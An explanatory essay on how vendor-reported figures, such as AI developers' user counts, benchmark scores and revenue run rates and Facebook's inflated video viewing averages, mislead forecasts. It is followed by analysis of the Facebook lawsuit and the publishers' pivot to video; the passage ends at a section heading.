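# Vendor-reported metrics in past technology bets and in AI forecasts

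## What is a vendor-reported figure, and how does a forecast come to depend on it?

A vendor-reported figure is a number about a product that comes from the company that makes or sells it, such as a carmaker's claim about fuel economy or a social network's count of its own users. A third-party figure is a number about the same product from somebody who does not sell it, such as a testing laboratory or a statistics office. The source of a figure does not determine whether it is right. Vendors publish plenty of accurate figures, and outsiders often have to work from small samples and get some wrong.

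People who plan around a new technology need numbers about it, and the vendor usually has them. News publishers moved into video in the mid-2010s while Facebook was overstating how long people watched. Telecoms companies laid fibre in the late 1990s while investors and officials repeated an exaggerated claim about the growth of internet traffic. Forecasts about artificial intelligence now rely on figures from the companies that build it, above all OpenAI (maker of the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and Google (the Alphabet subsidiary that makes Gemini).

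### What AI developers publish

Some of these figures measure capability, or what a model can do. The usual measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare models. The score also depends on the evaluation setup, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and model version. A model allowed to search the web during an exam can outscore the same model without web access, so two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

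Anthropic released two models on 9 November 2026 and announced improvements in "coding, reasoning, and vision" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Less than an hour later, Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported new high scores on "third-party benchmarks". Nobody without early access could have rerun the tests in that time. A score on a third-party benchmark is still vendor-reported if the developer runs the test on its own model and announces the result.

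Adoption figures count users or customers. The common unit is the weekly active user, an account or device that used the product at least once in a week. By early December 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly active users for ChatGPT, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that relays a Bloomberg report. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's count for the Gemini app passed one billion in October, but that count is monthly. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts.

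Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing counted 11,900 enterprises that each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. A company whose bill goes from $90,000 to $110,000 enters that count without being a new customer, so the twelvefold rise mixes new customers with existing ones that now spend more.

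Usage, or demand, is measured in tokens and in money. A token, roughly three-quarters of an English word, is the unit of text in which developers count and bill AI use. Rijo reported that Alphabet's API traffic (requests that other companies' software sends to its models) reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months. Forecasters often restate such growth as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. At a growth rate *g* per period, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) periods. With *g* at 0.4 a quarter, that is about 2.06 quarters, or six months.

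Token counts and revenue can diverge. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while its predecessor cost $10 and $50. With the same mix of customers, Anthropic has to sell 25 percent more tokens to earn the same revenue.

Fast-growing companies often report annualised revenue, or run rate, instead of a year's sales. They scale up sales from a short recent period to a full year, so a company that sold $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it sold in the other eleven months. The exact formula varies. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a description of Anthropic's formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got from an unnamed source. In that description, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds 12 times one month's subscription revenue.

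Developers also sell through cloud companies that keep a share of the price, which further complicates revenue figures. Gross revenue counts such a sale in full, and net revenue counts only the developer's share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI would record $20, if the 20% share that Semafor reported applies. Neither method is necessarily wrong. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which to use, depending on their contracts and on who controls the relationship with the customer.

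### From an event to a forecast

ChatGPT's user count illustrates how a forecast comes to depend on a company's private records, because OpenAI staff have described how they produce the count. When someone opens ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers log the visit. The log includes an email address if the person has signed in, and otherwise a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser.

Next the company chooses a definition. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) count distinct logins and cookies over a week, on consumer plans only. They say in a footnote that they expect this count to be somewhat higher than the number of people. One person may have two accounts, visit from a phone and a laptop without signing in, or clear their cookies and return. Leaving out business and education plans makes the count lower than it would be for all plans.

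The published figure for the end of July 2025 was more than 700 million weekly active users. Chatterji and colleagues also give it as nearly 10 percent of the world's adults, which introduces a denominator, the group or quantity that a total is divided by to get an average or a rate. Here, a total of accounts and browsers is divided by the number of adults. The paper excludes users who report being under 18 from its message samples but lists no such exclusion for the user count, so the 10 percent is probably a little high for that reason too, though nothing in the paper suggests it is wildly off.

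A published figure should come with its definition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, issued guidance on this in the Federal Register (2020). The Commission would generally expect a company that publishes a metric, such as daily or monthly active users, to define it clearly, explain the calculation and say why the number is useful to investors. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the difference and its effect. However, the guidance applies to the section of company filings in which managers discuss results, and most readers see these numbers in news stories.

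News stories tend to drop the definition. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which announced the study, has the phrase "700 million weekly active users". TechSpot changed this to "around 700 million people actively using ChatGPT each week". A year later, the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) didn't say whether the figure was weekly or monthly. Nobody lied and each change was small, but a reader of that headline can't tell what was counted.

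Finally a planner extends the trend. Suppose somebody in the autumn of 2025 took two numbers from the paper, almost 350 million users at the end of November 2024 and 700 million at the end of July 2025. That is one doubling in eight months, so a simple forecast for *t* months after July 2025 is

700 million × 2^(*t*/8).

The formula gives about 1.08 billion users for the end of December 2025 and nearly 2 billion for the end of July 2026. ChatGPT's actual count passed 900 million by February 2026, according to figures relayed by DoNews. At the end of July it was only about to reach one billion, according to internal company data reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI had meant to reach one billion by the end of 2025. The July forecast would have been about twice the actual count.

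The forecast missed partly because of its starting numbers. As the paper describes them, the 350 million are logged-in users, while the 700 million include people who use ChatGPT without an account, which OpenAI has allowed since April 2024. The paper says only that logged-out users were a minority, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the doubling came from the wider definition. The rest of the miss came from slowing growth.

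### Four ways a figure can mislead

A company can report a wrong figure by mistake when it announces one definition and its software computes another, as happened with Facebook's average viewing times for video. The inflation factor is the reported value divided by the true value. If viewers watch for 10 seconds on average and the company reports 16, the factor is 1.6 and the overstatement is 60 percent.

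More often the arithmetic is fine but the figure's definition doesn't match the reader's question, so the inflation factor depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is what customers paid for Claude, Anthropic's gross revenue is the right figure and the factor is 1. If the question is what Anthropic keeps, the factor is about 1.06 to 1.11, based on a source familiar with its finances who told Axios that net accounting would lower the figure by about 6 to 10 percent.

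Run rates cause more confusion than this. The tech critic Ed Zitron complained in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At (2025), that anyone who followed the business press would think OpenAI was going to make more than $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI had a run rate of $12 billion, which implied sales of about $1 billion in July. Zitron alleges that OpenAI and Anthropic reported or leaked annualised figures intentionally, but the figures would cause confusion whatever the companies' motives.

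Selective publication can also mislead without any false numbers. Suppose two models are equally good and a developer compares them on twenty benchmarks. By luck, the developer's own model will come out ahead on about ten. A launch page with only those ten would show it winning every comparison, and every score would be accurate. A company can also choose when to publish. Willison (2026), in a post from late May, lists the run rates that Anthropic had announced that year: $14 billion in February, more than $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Two of the three came with news of a funding round. Anthropic's growth was real, but a company that announces only new highs leaves a record that shows only increases.

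The last way to go wrong is to extend a true number too far, as the imaginary planner did with the ChatGPT count. A famous case from the telecoms boom was the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which had been roughly true for a short time in the mid-1990s. AI revenue is especially tempting to extrapolate because it has grown so fast recently. Kwok reported in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second. She warned that inferring lasting popularity from this "would be dangerous", given early signs that companies were tiring of AI.

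Only some of this involves deceit. A miscalculation is innocent at first, but not if the company finds it and says nothing. A vendor may pick a flattering definition to fool people, or because its accountants think it correct. Readers are often the ones who extrapolate a figure too far. Deceit depends on what people at the company knew and when they knew it, not on the size of the error, so an inflation factor of 1.6 can come from a blunder and a factor of 1.05 from fraud.

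### Why buyers use the figures anyway

Often only the vendor has the data. Anyone with the money can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is on sale, but outsiders cannot see OpenAI's login records or a private company's sales ledger. Chatterji and colleagues note that little public information exists on how people use chatbots. Surveys ask people to report their own use, which introduces biases, and the surveys they cite could not track actual conversations. The team's study is also vendor-reported, since six of its seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The team released the results of running its message-sorting method on 100,000 messages from a public dataset, so outsiders can check the method but not the count of users.

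Anthropic's finances were just as hard for outsiders to see. Investors had been pricing the company for years when it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described the document as the first real look at its finances. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from June, set out what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation is about 20 times annual sales using the $47 billion run rate from May, and about 50 times using first-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Both ratios use true numbers, and an outsider in June had little basis for choosing between them except a view about how long the growth would last.

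There is also a decent argument for believing such figures. Some commentators had dismissed Anthropic's run rates because they came from Anthropic, and Willison replied that the company had included them in its fundraising announcements. Lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and the prospectus would expose it within months. The prospectus has since come out, and the May figure is consistent with it. A run rate of $47 billion implies sales of about $3.9 billion a month, and second-quarter revenue, which was $11.6 billion according to Tully, averages about the same.

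## What was wrong with Facebook's video viewing figures?

From May 2014 to September 2016, Facebook overstated average video viewing times to advertisers and publishers. It divided the total time that everyone spent watching a video by only the number of people who had watched for at least three seconds. Facebook has admitted this error, but a group of advertisers sued, alleging that the overstatement was far larger than the company said and that its engineers had known about the error for more than a year. Facebook denied wrongdoing and paid $40 million to settle the case before trial. Its viewing figures never had to go through anything like Anthropic's prospectus.

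### Which videos the figure covered

Facebook videos play automatically, without sound, as people scroll through their feeds. Until 2014 the company told advertisers only how many times a video had started. In a private presentation to advertising partners in November 2013, Facebook called this "a weakness compared to YouTube". The marketing agency LLE One, which was suing Facebook, quoted the presentation in its *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018).

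In *Coming Soon* (2014), Facebook promised more detailed video metrics, including the number of views, the average duration of a view and a graph of where people stopped watching. It defined a view as three seconds or more. Facebook also used the average duration to calculate the average percentage of a video that people watched, so an error in the duration carried over to the percentage.

Later accounts disagree about which videos the error affected. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*, wrote that the wrong figures did not relate to paid advertisements, while the lawsuit was entirely about paid advertisements. Facebook's documents show that the metric covered both paid and unpaid videos. In its 2014 announcement, Facebook promised the new metrics for "all paid and organic videos uploaded directly to Facebook Pages" ("organic" means that nobody paid Facebook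 to show the video). In the *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Third Cause of Action* (2018), Facebook's lawyers called the two faulty figures "non-billable video ad metrics". Fortune (2016) reported that publishers also received the inflated number.

"Non-billable" means that Facebook didn't use the figure to calculate what advertisers owed. An advertiser might pay for impressions (the number of times an ad appeared) and also see the average viewing time as a guide to how well the ad had worked.

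### The wrong denominator

Facebook told its customers that average duration was the total time spent watching a video divided by the number of people who had played it. In August 2016 it posted a correction on its help pages, quoted in Millman's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*, saying that it had actually divided by only the number of people who had watched for three or more seconds.

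LLE One gave an example with four viewers who watch for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds. The total is 16 seconds, so the average is 4 seconds. Facebook's formula used the same total but left the first two viewers out of the count, so it divided 16 by 2 and gave an average of 8 seconds.

Some news reports got this slightly wrong. Quartz's *The pivot to video was based on a lie, lawsuit alleges* said that Facebook had ignored anything shorter than three seconds. If it had, the answer in the example would be 13 divided by 2, or 6.5 seconds, which is a valid average for the people who stayed. Facebook's formula instead gave 8 seconds, which isn't the average for any group of viewers.

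The size of the error follows from the formula. Let *T* be the total time spent watching, *N* the number of people for whom the video played, and *s* the share of them who reached three seconds. Then

true average = *T* / *N*

reported average = *T* / (*sN*)

inflation factor = reported average / true average = 1/*s*.

The viewing time cancels out, so the inflation factor depends only on the share of viewers who left in the first three seconds. If half the viewers left that early, Facebook doubled the average. If nine in ten did, it multiplied the average by ten.

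The formula therefore inflated the average most for videos that the fewest people kept watching. If two 15-second ads each play for 100 people, everyone who reaches three seconds might watch for ten, and everyone else might leave after one. With the first ad, 50 people stay. The total is 550 seconds, so the true average is 5.5 seconds, but Facebook's formula gives 11. With the second ad, only 10 people stay. The total is 190 seconds, so the true average is 1.9 seconds, but the formula gives 19. An advertiser comparing the two would pick the second ad, which 90 of the 100 people left after one second, unless they noticed that its reported average was longer than the ad itself.

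Some people noticed figures like this. Kristen Sussman, who runs the social media agency Social Distillery, told Marketplace (2016) about numbers that implied everyone who saw an ad had watched all of it. "I don't think it's mathematically possible," she said.

### How large was the overstatement?

Facebook told the ad-buying unit of Publicis, a large advertising group, that it had probably overestimated average viewing time by 60 to 80 percent. The Wall Street Journal reported this in September 2016. The plaintiffs, who had since obtained internal Facebook records through the lawsuit, put the overstatement at 150 to 900 percent. They also cited two cases from an internal Facebook summary, in which Facebook had reported an average of 2.0 seconds as 17.5 and an average of 2.4 seconds as 17.3.

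Since the inflation factor is 1/*s*, each figure implies a share of viewers who stayed for three seconds.

| Figure | Overstatement | Inflation factor | Implied share reaching three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's estimate, low end | 60% | 1.6 | 62.5% |
| Facebook's estimate, high end | 80% | 1.8 | 55.6% |
| Plaintiffs' estimate, low end | 150% | 2.5 | 40% |
| Plaintiffs' case, 2.4 seconds reported as 17.3 | 621% | 7.2 | 13.9% |
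| Plaintiffs' case, 2.0 seconds reported as 17.5 | 775% | 8.75 | 11.4% |
| Plaintiffs' estimate, high end | 900% | 10 | 10% |

None of these shares is absurd. In the 2.0-second case, if the people who scrolled past averaged one second of viewing, the 11.4 percent who stayed must have averaged 9.75 seconds. Those times seem believable for an ad with the sound off.

So the two estimates may both be right, but about different videos. Suppose four in every five plays were of videos on which 70 percent of people stayed, and the fifth was of an ad like the one in the 2.0-second case. Then about 58 percent of people stayed across all plays, and the overall average was about 72 percent too high. Facebook could have reported that figure honestly while some advertisers saw averages almost nine times too high.

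The plaintiffs thought this too generous. They described their two cases as "typical" and accused Facebook of knowingly leaving the Journal's lower range uncorrected. If the cases were typical of ads, telling an ad buyer 60 to 80 percent was badly misleading. But "typical" is the plaintiffs' word, and two cases can't show how common such large errors were. Facebook replied in its motion that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised "isolated statements from a handful of documents". LLE One didn't say which videos its 150 to 900 percent range covered.

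The shares in the table also assume that each person watched a video only once. Facebook described its denominator as a number of people in August 2016, but as a number of "views" in September. If it counted views, repeat views would have made the denominator larger and the error smaller, so the true shares would be below those in the table.

The other assumption is that nothing else was wrong with the metric. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook found in January 2015 that it was over-reporting the same two metrics by 40 percent for an unrelated reason, and that it fixed this gradually so that advertisers wouldn't notice. The 40 percent is ambiguous, because the plaintiffs also quote a worry inside Facebook about "a 40% drop", and a figure that drops by 40 percent when corrected was 67 percent too high. In any period when both faults were present, their inflation factors would have multiplied,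 and the wrong denominator would account for only part of the total inflation.

### What Facebook knew, and when

The plaintiffs' account begins in 2015, when several advertisers asked Facebook about videos with suspiciously high average percentages viewed, some of them 100 percent. In July an engineer handling one of these queries recalled a colleague's explanation. The engineer wrote that the average counted only views of more than three seconds "but use the total watch time (including those under 3s)". Facebook disclosed this error a year later. In June 2016 an engineering manager returned to the complaints and said there had been "no progress on the task for a year".

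Quartz and Meyer both say Facebook had known about the error since January 2015. In the plaintiffs' filing, that date refers to the separate 40 percent fault, and the earliest message about the denominator is the July message.

The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation is that in the summer of 2016 Facebook decided to correct the metrics but kept publishing wrong numbers for several more months while it prepared a "no PR" strategy. It would retire the old metrics and introduce correct ones under new names to "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math". In August, according to the plaintiffs, Facebook told some large advertisers that it had "recently discovered a discrepancy", while its own staff were writing that "we didn't recently discover a discrepancy".

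Facebook's public account was much shorter. It posted the help-page correction in August, and the Journal's story appeared on 22 September. The next day Facebook published an apology from David Fischer, its vice president of business and marketing partnerships, who wrote that the company had found the error "about a month ago" and fixed it immediately. He accurately described the faulty formula and said that the error had not affected billing, the number of video views or the total time spent watching. Facebook's replacement metric, average watch time, divides total watch time by the number of times a video played, however briefly, according to MarTech's *FAQ*. Publicis told its clients that Facebook was inventing new names for what the old metrics "were meant to measure in the first place".

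When a court unsealed the plaintiffs' new allegations in October 2018, Facebook denied that it had known about this error before the summer of 2016. It said it had found the problem itself and told customers when it did. In Nieman Lab's *Did Facebook's faulty data push news publishers to make terrible decisions* (2018), Laura Hazard Owen pointed out that the filing quotes Facebook employees without naming them. The line about obfuscating could have come from a junior programmer or from someone with the authority to decide.

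If the quotations are accurate, Facebook's "about a month ago" was untrue, since at least one engineer could describe the fault in July 2015 and a manager was working on it in June 2016. The quotations are weaker evidence that Facebook meant to inflate the figure from the start, because an engineer can know how a number is computed without noticing that the help page defines it differently. Another internal remark, that complaints had "been filed for a long time and we didn't fully investigate", sounds like neglect. The plaintiffs themselves alleged that the team responsible for fixing errors had shrunk to two engineers by September 2016, and that Facebook had never fully audited its video metrics.

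Facebook's other mistakes also point towards carelessness. MarTech listed a dozen errors that the company admitted between September 2016 and November 2017, and several had made Facebook's results look worse than they were. Facebook expected one correction to raise its count of video ads watched to the end by 35 percent.

By the plaintiffs' account, Facebook knew in the summer of 2016 that the numbers were wrong and kept publishing them, which carelessness doesn't explain. The August correction counts somewhat in its favour, because a company determined to hide the error wouldn't have disclosed the faulty formula on its help pages a month before the newspapers found out. But a help page notice was an inconspicuous way to tell more than a million customers.

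### The advertisers' lawsuit

Advertisers first sued in October 2016, and the main issue was whether a metric they weren't billed on could have cost them money. At a June 2017 hearing reported by Courthouse News, Facebook's lawyer argued that the company's contracts never promised viewing data, let alone accurate data. Robert Eglet, a lawyer for the advertisers, compared Facebook to a baseball scout who reports batting averages but leaves out the strike-outs.

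In Digiday's *Facebook's video metrics screw-up, explained*, the large agencies GroupM and Horizon Media said the error had not affected the prices or audiences of their campaigns. Agencies mostly bought on impressions, ten-second views and completed views. GroupM also used Moat, an outside measurement company, and already knew that people watched for only a short time. This is decent evidence that the error did big agencies little harm, but it is weak evidence about small businesses that had no outside measurement and relied on Facebook's dashboard.

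Judge Thelton Henderson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first group of plaintiffs' unfair competition claim in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Facebook's Motion to Dismiss* (2017), because they never said that they had seen the faulty metrics. He allowed them to try again, but six of the eight plaintiffs then dropped out, according to Facebook. Henderson also rejected part of Facebook's defence, finding its general disclaimer about errors "too vague" to warn customers that Facebook might not check its metrics for two years.

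LLE One and its fellow plaintiff, Jonathan Murdough, took over the case. Both said they had seen the inflated figures and had bought more advertising because of them. LLE One also said it had kept buying Facebook video ads after the correction. This suggests that the average viewing time was not its only reason to buy, though it doesn't refute its claim to have overspent.

In 2018 the plaintiffs added a fraud claim based on the internal records. Facebook asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that they had not specified how they relied on the metrics. The court refused in April 2019, according to *Facebook Fails to Nix Advertisers' Fraud Claims* (2019), published by Gibbs Law Group, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling only allowed the claim to go forward.

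Facebook and the advertisers suing it reached a deal on 11 June 2019, three days before the plaintiffs were due to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected advertisers. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2019), Facebook agreed to pay $40 million, denied liability and said it wanted to avoid the expense and uncertainty of further litigation. Morris (2019) reported in *Facebook Will Pay $40 Million to Settle Advertiser Lawsuits* that the company was still calling the suit "without merit" that October.

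Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval in June 2020, in *Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). The class had more than a million members. After $12 million for their lawyers and about $738,000 in costs, the fund had an average of less than $28 left for each member, to be divided in proportion to what each had spent. White listed the questions that the advertisers had in common, including "whether Facebook resolved the error promptly after discovering it", which no court decided because the case was settled.

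Only people and companies that had paid for video ads between February 2015 and September 2016 could collect compensation. A news publisher that had posted videos without buying ads received the same inflated averages but got nothing, even if it had since laid off writers to make more video.

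## Did those figures cause publishers to replace writers with video?

The inflated averages were probably a small part of the reason. News publishers cut writing jobs to make more video in 2016 and 2017, and many journalists still blame Facebook's faulty metric. But most of the best-known cuts came after Facebook admitted the error and replaced the metric. Facebook was also pushing publishers towards video in other ways, and some publishers were in trouble anyway.

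### Seven restructurings

When the advertisers' allegations became public in October 2018, Owen, writing for Nieman Lab, reviewed publishers' announcements and listed seven publishers that had cut staff or text articles in favour of video. Other outlets reported how many people lost their jobs, including Poynter (2016) for Mashable, Digiday's *A general atmosphere of ambient dread* for MTV News and Poynter (2017) for Mic.

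| Publisher | Date | What it cut | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mashable | April 2016 | At least two dozen editorial staff | Its stories and ads now ran on social networks, streaming services and television |
| Bleacher Report | February 2017 | Mostly editorial operations staff | More spending on "higher-quality content", including video and prominent writers |
| MTV News | June 2017 | About a dozen staff | Short videos suited young people's habits |
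| Fox Sports | June 2017 | Written content | Fans' "growing appetite for premium video" |
| Vocativ | June 2017 | All written stories | A "dramatic increase in demand" for video |
| Vice | July 2017 | About 60 of 3,000 staff | More resources for video production |
| Mic | August 2017 | 25 staff | Video would become "a dominant form of news consumption" |

People call all of these a "pivot to video", but the phrase fits some better than others. It fits Vocativ exactly, since the company told Poynter (2017) that it would "focus exclusively on video content" for social media and other platforms. Bleacher Report was spending on well-known writers as well as video, and Mashable was turning towards television as much as Facebook. Reuters' *News Site Mashable Lays Off Staffers, Shifts Focus* (2016) described Mashable's new focus as digital storytelling and television, and TheWrap's *Mashable lays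 off staffers, top editor in shift to video* (2016) noted that Turner, a cable television company, had led a $15 million investment in Mashable a week earlier.

The list also omits some cuts. Vice had already laid off about 15 digital news staff in 2016 to prioritise video, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The Huffington Post restructured in January 2016, but Fortune (2016) reported that it was shrinking its television-style operation, HuffPost Live, and merging it with its other video teams.

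Most publishers did not replace their writers with video. In September 2017, the trade publication Digiday surveyed more than 50 executives, and 80 percent of them said that video made up less than a quarter of what they produced (*For most publishers, video is less than 25 percent of total content*).

### Most of the cuts came after the correction

Facebook apologised on 23 September 2016. Of the seven restructurings, only Mashable's came before the apology. The other six came five to eleven months after it, when Facebook had replaced the metric and anyone in the business could have read about the error. Business Insider's *Publishers are fired up at Facebook and blaming the company for layoffs* wrongly dated all seven between February and July 2016. Those dates make Facebook look much more to blame, because every publisher would have made its cuts while the wrong averages were still on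 its dashboard. The same article correctly puts Mic's layoffs in 2017.

If average viewing times had persuaded executives to bet on video, the correction should have made them hesitate. Instead, more of them cut writers.

The error could still have had some effect after Facebook fixed it. A publisher that hired a video team in 2015 because of high average viewing times would still have been paying that team in 2017. Until October 2018, when the plaintiffs' much higher estimate of the overstatement became public, publishers had only Facebook's estimate. A publisher that used it to scale down its old averages might have kept overrating its old videos, although the new metric would have given it accurate averages for new ones.

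But even Facebook's inflated averages would hardly have convinced an editor that its users were engrossed in news video. In November 2015 the BBC posted 41 clips about the Paris terrorist attacks on Facebook, which drew 99 million views. *The Future of Online News Video*, a report from Oxford's Reuters Institute, gives the average viewing time as 25 seconds on Facebook, against about 90 seconds on the BBC's own site. The BBC presumably got the Facebook average from Facebook, which was overstating such averages at the time, so the real gap was probably wider.

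View counts were much more flattering. Facebook's had reached 8 billion a day, up 75 percent in a year. The error didn't affect view counts or total watch time. Multiplying Facebook's views by its inflated average would even have given roughly the right total watch time, because both figures used the same three-second cut-off.

Mic justified its cuts with a figure of this kind. Its chief executive, Chris Altchek, wrote in a memo quoted by TheWrap that "visual journalism" already accounted for 75 percent of the time its audience spent with Mic. That figure could have been accurate if it included viewing on Facebook. So a publisher could have bet heavily on video without relying on any miscalculated number.

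### Why people blame Facebook anyway

Owen's colleagues at Nieman Lab heard in 2016 and 2017 about enormous audiences for news video on Facebook, although nobody they knew was watching any. They thought this was because they were too old or too deep in the media bubble. Owen thinks publishers did much the same, assuming that Facebook's data was better than theirs and that "their own eyes were wrong".

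Facebook's executives encouraged the shift to video. Mark Zuckerberg told BuzzFeed News in April 2016 that he wouldn't be surprised if video made up most of what people saw and shared on Facebook in five years. That June, Nicola Mendelsohn, a Facebook vice president, told a Fortune conference that text was declining every year and that the feed would "probably be all video" in five years. By the plaintiffs' account, Facebook's engineers already knew of complaints about the video metrics, but nothing suggests that Mendelsohn did.

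Publishers also couldn't easily check the figures. Many of the publishers the Reuters Institute interviewed said most of their video viewing now happened on Facebook and other platforms, where they depended on the platform's numbers. Some people inside publishing companies had contrary evidence. Aram Zucker-Scharff, who had built video software and metrics, said on Twitter in 2018 that he had spent years arguing internally against video as a strategy, and that the numbers from his own tools "never matched what was promised".

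This is a plausible account of how executives thought, but the direct evidence for it is thin. None of the announcements Owen quotes mentions average viewing time or names Facebook. An executive would not admit to relying on another company's metrics in a public statement about layoffs, so this doesn't prove much either way. Owen concedes that outsiders can't see what data each publisher had, and that it is impossible to separate the damage done by the pivot from the trouble that led publishers to attempt it.

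### What else pushed publishers towards video

Facebook was predicting the contents of a feed that it controlled. Fortune (2016) reported in May on data from NewsWhip, which tracks activity on social networks. Likes, comments and shares on articles that the ten biggest publishers on Facebook had linked to showed a "noticeable decline" over the previous few months. Meanwhile, Facebook seemed to be promoting video. A publisher that depended on Facebook for readers could see from sound third-party data that engagement with its articles was falling. Making video was a reasonable response even if the publisher thought its readers preferred text.

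Facebook also paid some media companies and celebrities to make live video. *Facebook Is Paying Millions to News Outlets and Celebrities* (Ingram, 2016) describes a document, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, according to which Facebook had signed as many as 140 contracts worth $50 million. The average contract was worth about $357,000, but Poynter (2016) listed annual deals of $3.05 million for BuzzFeed, $3.03 million for The New York Times and $2.5 million for CNN. Facebook paid Mashable too. In January 2017, Fortune (2017) reported that the "gravy train may be ending". The payments may help explain why publishers built video teams in 2016, but they are a poor explanation for why publishers cut writers the following summer.

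Advertising gave publishers a more lasting reason to make video. The New York Times sold out of national pre-roll ads, which play before a video, usually by the end of the summer, according to Axios' *Slow your pre-roll* (2017). The Wall Street Journal put all its video outside its paywall because video ads earned more. Phillip Picardi, a magazine editor, thought in 2018 that the pressure to make video had come from advertisers, who liked it because it got around ad-blocking software and guaranteed that somebody had seen the ad. The Reuters Institute had warned in 2016 that these returns probably wouldn't last, since the amount of new video would push prices down.

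Publishers also had troubles of their own, which are best documented at MTV News. Blavity reported web analytics showing that views of its editorial content fell 64 percent between October 2016 and June 2017. Some fall was likely because October was the last full month before a presidential election, but 64 percent is a lot. Dan Fierman, who ran MTV News, had answered to five bosses in 16 months, according to a Billboard article quoted by Awful Announcing. A new executive might well have cut an expensive operation with a shrinking audience, whatever Facebook was saying about video.

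Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University, responded to the 2018 allegations by arguing that news organisations had switched to video out of desperation or because they hadn't understood what their audiences wanted, regardless of pressure from Facebook. Her argument seems to understate Facebook's influence a little, since desperate companies are most likely to follow a confident platform that pays them. But it fits the timing better than the claim that a miscalculated average caused the switch.

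### The evidence that readers preferred text

Publishers had reasons at the time to doubt the enthusiasm for video. The Reuters Institute's June 2016 study used data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic on news sites, for 30 outlets between December 2015 and February 2016. The outlets, 17 of them American, included broadcasters, newspapers and online-only publishers. On average, 6.5 percent of an outlet's pages contained video, but visitors spent only 2.5 percent of their time on those pages.

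The two percentages don't quite show that people avoided video. The 6.5 percent is a share of pages, not of visits, and a news site has many pages that hardly anybody opens. Few people may have opened the video pages, and those who did may have stayed. The 2.5 percent is still informative by itself, and it probably overstates the time people spent watching, because a page with a video usually has text on it too.

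The researchers checked this with publishers, who said video accounted for around 10 percent of visitors and of time, and often much less. They also surveyed people in 26 countries, and a majority in each preferred text to video, from 68 percent in the United States and Germany to 80 percent in Italy. Among people who didn't watch news video online, 41 percent said reading was quicker and more convenient.

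All the Chartbeat data came from publishers' own websites, so an executive could accept it and still argue that the audience for video was on Facebook. The Guardian's figures supported that argument. Video starts on its site grew 45 percent in the year to May 2016, while its three-second views on Facebook grew 136 percent in eight months. But almost 40 percent of the 500 most successful Facebook videos from news publishers in February 2016 were lifestyle or entertainment, not news. At The Telegraph, The Guardian and The Independent, an animal video came first or second.

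In January 2017, before six of the seven restructurings, the analytics company Parse.ly published a larger comparison, *Exploring the Success of Post Formats*, which covered more than 700 publishers over two years. For each publisher, Parse.ly compared the time people actively spent on up to 2,000 random articles of 200 to 600 words with the time they spent on up to 2,000 posts in each other format. At the median site, video posts got 0.7 times the engaged time of the 200-to-600-word articles, while articles over 1,000 words got 1.8 times the engaged time of those same articles.

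News coverage of this result usually said that video got 30 percent less attention than the average post, but left out that Parse.ly defined a video post as one with a tag such as "video" and fewer than 200 words. Text posts of that length got 0.8 times the engaged time of ordinary articles, so much of the gap may come from video posts being short. Parse.ly also excluded any site with fewer than 30 posts in a format, and many publishers didn't tag their videos consistently, so the video result rests on far fewer than 700 sites.

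Less engaged time doesn't necessarily mean less revenue. If a post's revenue were proportional to its engaged time, a video with 0.7 times the engaged time of an ordinary article would have to earn about 1.43 times as much per minute to match it. A publisher whose video ads paid that well could have believed Parse.ly's result and still made more video.

The survey evidence was more mixed than critics of the pivot usually admit. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults more likely than their elders to prefer reading news* found in 2016 that 46 percent of Americans preferred to watch the news and 35 percent preferred to read it. Most of the watchers, however, were older people who liked television. Among adults under 30, roughly four in ten preferred each. Of the young readers, 81 percent preferred to get news online, compared with 37 percent of the young watchers. Together, these figures imply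 that about a third of young adults preferred reading the news online and about 15 percent preferred watching it there. MTV News justified its cuts by young people's habits, but the evidence on preferences was against it.

### What happened to the publishers

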